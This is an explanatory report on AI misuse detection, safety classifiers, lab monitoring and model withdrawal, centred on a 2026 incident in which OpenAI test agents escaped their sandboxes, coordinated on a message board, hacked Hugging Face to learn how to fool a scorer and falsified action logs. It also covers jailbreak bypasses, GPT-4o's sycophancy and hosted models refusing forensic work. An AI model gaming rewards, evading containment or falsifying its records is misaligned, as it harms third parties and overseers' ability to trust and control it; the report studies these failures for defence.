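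Claude can also assess a conversation after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the conversation involves anything harmful. Claude names the type of harm, notes whether it refused, gives a one-sentence explanation and assigns a priority score for human review. Anthropic has used this method since June 2026, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

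Other software compares summaries of many conversations, as described earlier for influence operations. Human investigators then look into the most serious cases. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn suspected violators, slow down or suspend their access, or ban them. Anthropic can notify any victims an investigation uncovers, and it shares what it learns with governments and other companies.

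Investigations also change what the software looks for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. They rated each attacker's risk from 0 to 100, and the 2025 spying group scored 100. Yet the group used only 30 of the methods in a standard catalogue of cyberattacks, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. It stood out because it set up Claude to carry out one stage after another with little human help. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect that pattern.

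Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, mostly for violations unrelated to spying, which can include using Claude from an unsupported country. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 3% (1,700 of 52,000) in the previous six months. Most banned users never appeal, so these figures don't show how many bans were mistakes.

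### How accurate and how expensive

In the latest published results, from Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The catch rates leave out any misuse that both systems missed. Nobody knows the true catch rate, because there is no complete list of the misuse.

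Another way to measure a safeguard is to pay people to attack it. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking their system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. None found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. These results may overstate the safeguard's strength, since expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in an earlier version.

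This kind of protection now takes much less computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of the system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues' version needs 3.5% as much extra computing as the system it replaced. If that system needed about as much as the first version, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of queries.

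Fable 5 launched with much stricter safeguards, which redirected under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests Anthropic was right to block, so the share of mistakes must be lower. Many of the mistakes were deliberate, because Anthropic knew that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

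The margin made Fable 5 much less useful for some scientific work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards active. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August and cut its blocks by about 85%. The new classifier still blocks dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, whose safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic still kept a wide margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking.

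### Finding a few serious cases among millions

Because serious misuse is rare, a classifier with a low false alarm rate can still flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are serious attempts to cause harm. A classifier that catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

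If each flag took 20 minutes to review, the provider would need about 4,200 reviewers working eight hours a day. It also could not reasonably ban everyone the classifier flagged, because nearly all of them would be innocent.

A second check makes the task manageable. If it passes 1% of the false flags and 95% of the true ones, about 1,000 harmless conversations and 90 serious ones remain. About 45 people could review those in a day. Roughly one in twelve would be serious, and the two checks would have missed ten of the original hundred serious conversations.

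This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Two similar classifiers may both wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry question, in which case the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason they combined the probe with a classifier.

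Looking at an account's whole history helps with attacks that are hard to spot in any one conversation. Suppose the classifier has only a 5% chance of flagging each conversation in a careful attack. An attacker who holds 100 such conversations still has an 88% chance of setting off at least three flags. For an ordinary user with 100 conversations and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of three flags is less than one in 6,000. (Both calculations assume that the flags are independent. In reality, a legitimate security researcher might set off dozens.)

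The same arithmetic may explain why Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign, and why it did so late. A long operation leaves more evidence than a single question does, but the evidence takes time to build up, and the attackers can do damage in the meantime.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of harm. Stopping a spying campaign halfway still protects the organisations the attackers haven't reached, but someone making a biological weapon might need only one missing piece of advice. Anthropic thinks long-running help from a model increases this danger more than a single exchange does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one exchange could still help an attacker substantially. If he is right, a provider has to block the answer, because finding it in the logs a week later may be too late.

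### What the provider could not see

Anthropic's bans cut the attackers off from Claude but did not remove them from networks they had already entered. The victims had to do that, which is why the warnings were important. Most of the roughly 30 targets had no confirmed break-in. Anthropic's intervention, the targets' own defences and Claude's mistakes may each explain part of that, but the published evidence doesn't separate their effects. As Beaumont pointed out, the techniques were familiar, so defenders already have ways to detect them whether or not an AI model carries them out.

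Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. If they moved the work to another provider, that company would have to detect them itself. If they moved it to a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider or inference host would have logs to search.

Attackers kept using the method after the bans. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it used by every type of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. Some attackers also used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. Their activity then appeared under the legitimate customer's name, so checking customers' identities would not have exposed them. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

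Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in that period. This is encouraging, and the models' stricter safeguards may well be the reason. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if its monitoring had missed the attackers.

A provider can also fail to monitor its own service. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in August that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so nobody was alerted.

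Anthropic later ran a model over every message people sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but says it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. Mowshowitz shares that worry and notes that such mistakes tend to last a long time and can affect many conversations.

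Critics of central control worry about this kind of single point of failure. One wrong setting disabled two safeguards for almost a year, and no outside party could have noticed. The 2025 campaign is still good evidence that a provider can detect and interrupt a serious attack on its own service, but much weaker evidence that society can rely on the provider to do so, particularly when attackers can use other models.

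### The privacy cost

A provider has to let software inspect nearly everyone's conversations to find a few attackers. People discuss their illnesses, legal problems and unpublished work with these models, and most have done nothing suspicious.

Anthropic's investigations give an idea of how much a provider can learn about its users. In one of the 2026 cases, it reported that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates and that one was interviewing for a job at a particular security company. Few people will object to Anthropic investigating hackers, but it could learn similar things about anyone who talks to Claude. Governments can also request the records, and some requests cover the content of conversations. Anthropic handles these requests under the applicable laws. How much this should worry a user depends a good deal on which government is asking.

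One reply is that investigators can mostly work from the software's summaries instead of reading the conversations, which greatly reduces how much private text they see. But the software still inspects the original conversations, and a false alarm may lead a person to read one. In the example with 100 million conversations, reviewers would still receive about 1,000 harmless ones every day.

Keeping less data also makes some investigations impossible. Anthropic could check its contractors' conversations afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. The company evidently considers retention relevant to safety. By April 2026 it had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, and in June it announced the 30-day retention rule for its most capable models.

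In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its monitoring system for businesses that want Anthropic to retain none of their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system helps these customers find misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer therefore does part of the monitoring. This should work best against an employee or a thief who abuses the customer's account, because the customer also wants to catch that person. A customer that is itself planning an attack has no such motive, so Anthropic would still need some way to detect that customer.

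## The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing in its own laboratory broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No customer was involved, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI owned the models and the machines they ran on, which gave it more control than a provider has over a product its customers are using. Even so, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that its models were responsible.

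### Ten weeks of warning signs

The models were working as agents, so each copy could run commands and work on a task for a long time without a person directing it. Their task was ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse requests and left out the classifiers that check customers' requests (OpenAI, 2026). Instead, it relied on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, a virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents.

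That isolation had begun to fail two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file it needed. OpenAI had given these agents no way to communicate, but others found such notes and left their own, and the notes developed into a shared message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both the board and the internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to July's problems did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

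A security tool raised another alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents had improvised a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the internal service they were using. Security staff then found that an intruder had gained administrator rights over the service, and they rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

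A day later the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, mostly over the weekend, the agents used these credentials and some previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

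Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity on the company's internal systems, where agents gained full control of a research cluster the same day. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

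### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A shorter summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released.

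Much of the trouble started with tasks that may have no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way, and they put most of their effort into fooling it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not raise their scores.

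Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. One noted that it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI has since started training its models to distrust instructions like that.

The agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries. These were small tests that a reader could easily spot, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors read. A monitor that depends on such records would still be unreliable if a later model falsified them well.

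The investigation covered mostly 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read themselves, so AI agents did much of the analysis. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), these included one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not believe it misled them, but they cannot confirm that.

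### How Hugging Face caught it

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own defences. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that collects warning signs from across the company's computers and uses a language model to separate the serious ones from everyday noise. Several of these signs together pointed to a break-in. The company closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. Tampering would have put everyone who downloaded them at risk.

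The system could detect the attack without information about which model was attacking, or whether the attacker was a model at all. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this sort of defence, which works however an attacker got the ability to attack. It caught the agents about six days before OpenAI's own alert, though they had been inside for most of a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

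Next the staff had to work out what the intruder had done. They had a log of more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. AI agents used it to reconstruct the sequence of the attack, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took them hours, where people would usually have needed days. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the later technical account, was struck that the intruder had only simulated the destructive commands.

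### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face had first tried hosted models for this analysis. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

To analyse an attack with a model, an investigator has to give it the attacker's commands and malicious code, often in large quantities. A classifier that looks for such material will detect it whether the sender is investigating a break-in or planning one. A more permissive setting would have let Hugging Face's requests through, but it would also have helped an intruder who submitted the same log and asked which of his attempts had come closest to succeeding. Trusted-access programmes are meant to distinguish investigators from attackers, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident.

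So the team switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware, where no provider's filter could block the requests. The team also avoided sending the stolen credentials and the attacker's code to a third party, which a hosted model would have required.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before they need it. That's sound advice for a company with the right machines and staff. A hospital or a town council probably has neither. It could pay an inference host to run the model, but would then be sending its secrets to an outside company again.

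Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. It is a clear example of a safeguard hindering a defender, but I can't tell how much harm the refusals did, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and does not say how much time it lost before changing models.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint on to the providers. At that point it assumed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. In fact, the model's developer had reduced the safeguards itself for a test.

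### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and by 25 July had shut down all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It put the weights in restricted storage. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. When it published its account in late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

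OpenAI then rebuilt the isolation around its tests. Risky work now has to run in more strictly separated virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that a single broken barrier should no longer give an agent internet access. OpenAI also regularly uses its own models to attack these barriers and find weak points.

The larger change was to monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model, uses tools.

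The new system works in stages, much like the classifiers for customers' conversations. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions and the model's written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

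Agents like these can do a lot in an hour. According to OpenAI's log, they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and had shared the stolen credentials with one another 26 minutes later. But they could not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until about 16:07, so pausing them within an hour would have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI hopes that severe cases will eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

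All this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the agents themselves use, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons seem to add less than 1%, but they only look for a few kinds of dangerous content in a conversation. OpenAI's system has to follow long series of actions and judge whether, taken together, they do something nobody asked for.

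The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring and has not disclosed how much of its total computing it now monitors. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell what the system costs the company overall or how much work is still unmonitored.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. In this incident the agents wrote quite openly about their cheating, which made them easier to catch than a model that hid it would be.

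### A failed controller or too little monitoring

Critics of central control can point out that OpenAI had all the powers that the case for such control relies on, and its models still attacked another company without its knowledge. Forlini wrote in July that this cast doubt on OpenAI's ability to monitor its agents responsibly. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that developers leave other people to pay for defences outside the model, and Delangue was in effect asking OpenAI to pay for some of them.

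OpenAI sees the same events as a reason to monitor more. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. On this view, the safeguards work and OpenAI was wrong to run the models without them.

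The claim about the alert deserves some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so they would be expected to recognise it. Nobody outside the company has checked the result, and, as OpenAI says, the next incident may look different.

A lack of monitoring also explains only part of the failure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate systems that failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is fair for the days of the break-in, but people at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May, and others saw it again on 27 June and let the run continue. In early July the security team found a serious compromise, and testing restarted within two days. More monitoring would have given these people more alerts, but it isn't clear that they would have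 responded differently. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the extra computing, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. However, it is an internal rule, so OpenAI can relax it without asking anyone.

The events after 20 July support central control more strongly. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but had no control over the model behind them. OpenAI shut that model down everywhere within days of understanding what had happened. No one could have done this if copies of the weights had been on thousands of private disks. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and some of their users will attack on purpose. Companies in Hugging Face's position will then have to rely even more on their own defences.

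The case is limited as evidence about deployed models because it involved an unreleased model in a laboratory test, with its safeguards deliberately reduced and far more computing time than customers can buy. It reveals little about how well OpenAI monitors the public's use of ChatGPT, and no check on customers would have prevented it. However, it undermines the assumption that an unreleased model is under control.

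According to OpenAI's technical report, all current leading models, including other companies', sometimes find unintended ways to earn their rewards, which is the behaviour that started this attack. Outsiders cannot easily know whether this has led to other break-ins, because they depend on developers to disclose such incidents voluntarily. After the attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, The Decoder reported. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with such investigations: their worry that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgements in drafting it.

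Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if developers do nothing else. Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they are still as determined to cheat, they will look for new holes. She wants developers to train models that aren't motivated to cheat, and she thinks this will require rules that apply equally to every company. Competition is one reason to agree that such rules are needed. OpenAI gave up two weeks of training and a lot of computing for its new safeguards, while Anthropic, whose filters had been off for almost a year on its contractor platforms, said its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

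## Withdrawing a model after release

OpenAI could shut down the research model that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI held every copy and no customer depended on the model. A provider can also withdraw a model that millions of people use, which can stop a harm everywhere at once. But anyone who can make the provider withdraw a model can also take it away from people who need it.

### The GPT-4o reversal

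OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

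Users noticed within days. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and said that AI experts and former executives were worried too. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a provider places before every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

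OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so asking users whether they liked the result was a poor way to find this fault. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

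OpenAI could not have recalled downloaded copies in this way, and a correction would have spread more slowly. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands. A company that had fine-tuned the faulty version for its own product would have had to fine-tune the corrected one too, and its customers would have had to wait.

Central control had also spread the flaw. OpenAI replaced the old model for everybody in two days. It didn't announce the change in advance, because it expected the difference to be subtle. People running their own copies would have kept the old version until they chose to switch, so fewer would have encountered the problem that weekend. Still, this was close to an ideal case for withdrawal because ordinary users could see the fault, a better version was ready, and nobody lost the service.

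### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

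The letter cited national security without giving details. The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used the power it had. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied that the technique involved only routine defensive work, and that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small model Claude Haiku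 4.5. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre also found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

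Neither fits very well. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the world. Someone who uses a hosted model receives answers, not the model. Between 2009 and 2014 the department issued three advisory opinions saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

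Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a better argument for the government. Through distillation, a foreign company could use a model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this hard to reconcile with existing rules, which let companies release a program's machine-readable form to foreigners inside the United States even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

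An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court had little time to examine it.

### How the models came back

Mythos returned first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", all American organisations, and their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. The government lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

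By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic said these commitments were partly existing work and partly its own new proposals. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

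### For and against the order

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said they didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

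The best argument for acting this way is the need for speed. If a model gives the public a working cyberweapon, attackers can use it while officials are still consulting each other. A government can restore a wrongly suspended model within weeks, but it can't undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Suspending a model before the evidence is complete may therefore be reasonable. The order also produced a better filter in 18 days, although Anthropic might have built one without it.

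However, suspension also creates security risks. The bypass concerned Fable, but the order also covered Mythos. Only vetted organisations were using Mythos, and they used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Each week without it gave attackers more time to find the same flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Rozenshtein points out that the ban on foreign nationals could also have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from working on the repair.

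Critics also objected to the lack of a published standard. All current safeguards have narrow gaps, so Anthropic argued that applying the same test to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, had publicly celebrated the order. Without a standard, nobody can rule out that the government acted out of spite, though this doesn't prove that it did. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

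### What customers learned

In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) thinks lifting the order could not undo the damage it had done, because customers had learned that relying on a hosted American model for anything essential might be unwise. He found this view especially common in Europe, but said many more American companies were also discussing open models. The most capable open models come from China.

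A second American supplier offers less protection than it seems, because the same government has power over both. On the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. If each supplier is unavailable 2% of the time, and half of that downtime comes from government orders that affect both, then both are unavailable at once about 1% of the time, 25 times as often as if their outages were independent.

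In June, most customers could fall back on older models, so the disruption was limited. But a government that uses this power often, or without explaining why, may push customers towards models that no one can withdraw, which would make the power less useful in a real emergency.

### The Pentagon's objection to a developer's influence

Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth was also about control over a model, but in this case the government objected to the company's control. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. In March he designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

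Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the reasons given by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official: Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this made him wonder whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

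On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, however good the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". By this reasoning, even a customer with its own copy of a model would depend on the developer for the next version.

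Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between obeying and receiving the label.

The worry about reliability is fair, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by not buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer told the court in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Designating the company a security risk also barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

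Anthropic's case was still open in mid-November. On 13 October the company had asked the full Washington appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in September stays in force until the full court acts. A federal court in California set aside a separate designation, made under a narrower law, on 27 August.

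### Who should decide

A provider that hosts a model can withdraw it, but someone still has to judge when withdrawal is justified, and it matters who does. OpenAI made that judgment itself with GPT-4o, badly before the launch and well afterwards. In June, Anthropic still had the ability to withdraw its model, but the Commerce Department decided when to use it. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic might one day make such a decision about a military system. In both disputes, the government wanted the final say over a model it did not run.

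One way to improve the judgment is to agree in advance on what counts as serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to discover. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would have scored low on at least the first two. Such a scale could make an order like the one in June easier to justify or to challenge, though the companies writing the scale sell the models it would apply to.

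Days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards and the procedure, and two members of the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July. Kessler was less keen on new rules, and told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary process for new models.

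Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology while their commercial interests conflict with that role. Outside review would help, but it takes time. The Pentagon dispute has been in court since March, whereas OpenAI reversed its update in days. A workable arrangement might let a provider or an official suspend a model immediately and require an independent body to confirm the decision soon afterwards.

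The developer of an open-weight model has to finish judging it before publication, without having seen how the public will use it. Tests at that stage can miss problems, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o's flattery.

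## Sexual image abuse: open generators and Grok

Image generators make or edit pictures from a written request. Some, such as Stable Diffusion, are open-weight models, so nobody can withdraw downloaded copies. Others run on a provider's servers, including the one in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People have used both kinds to make sexual images of children, and of women without their consent, so this harm has occurred both with and without a company controlling the model.

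### Counting the abuse images

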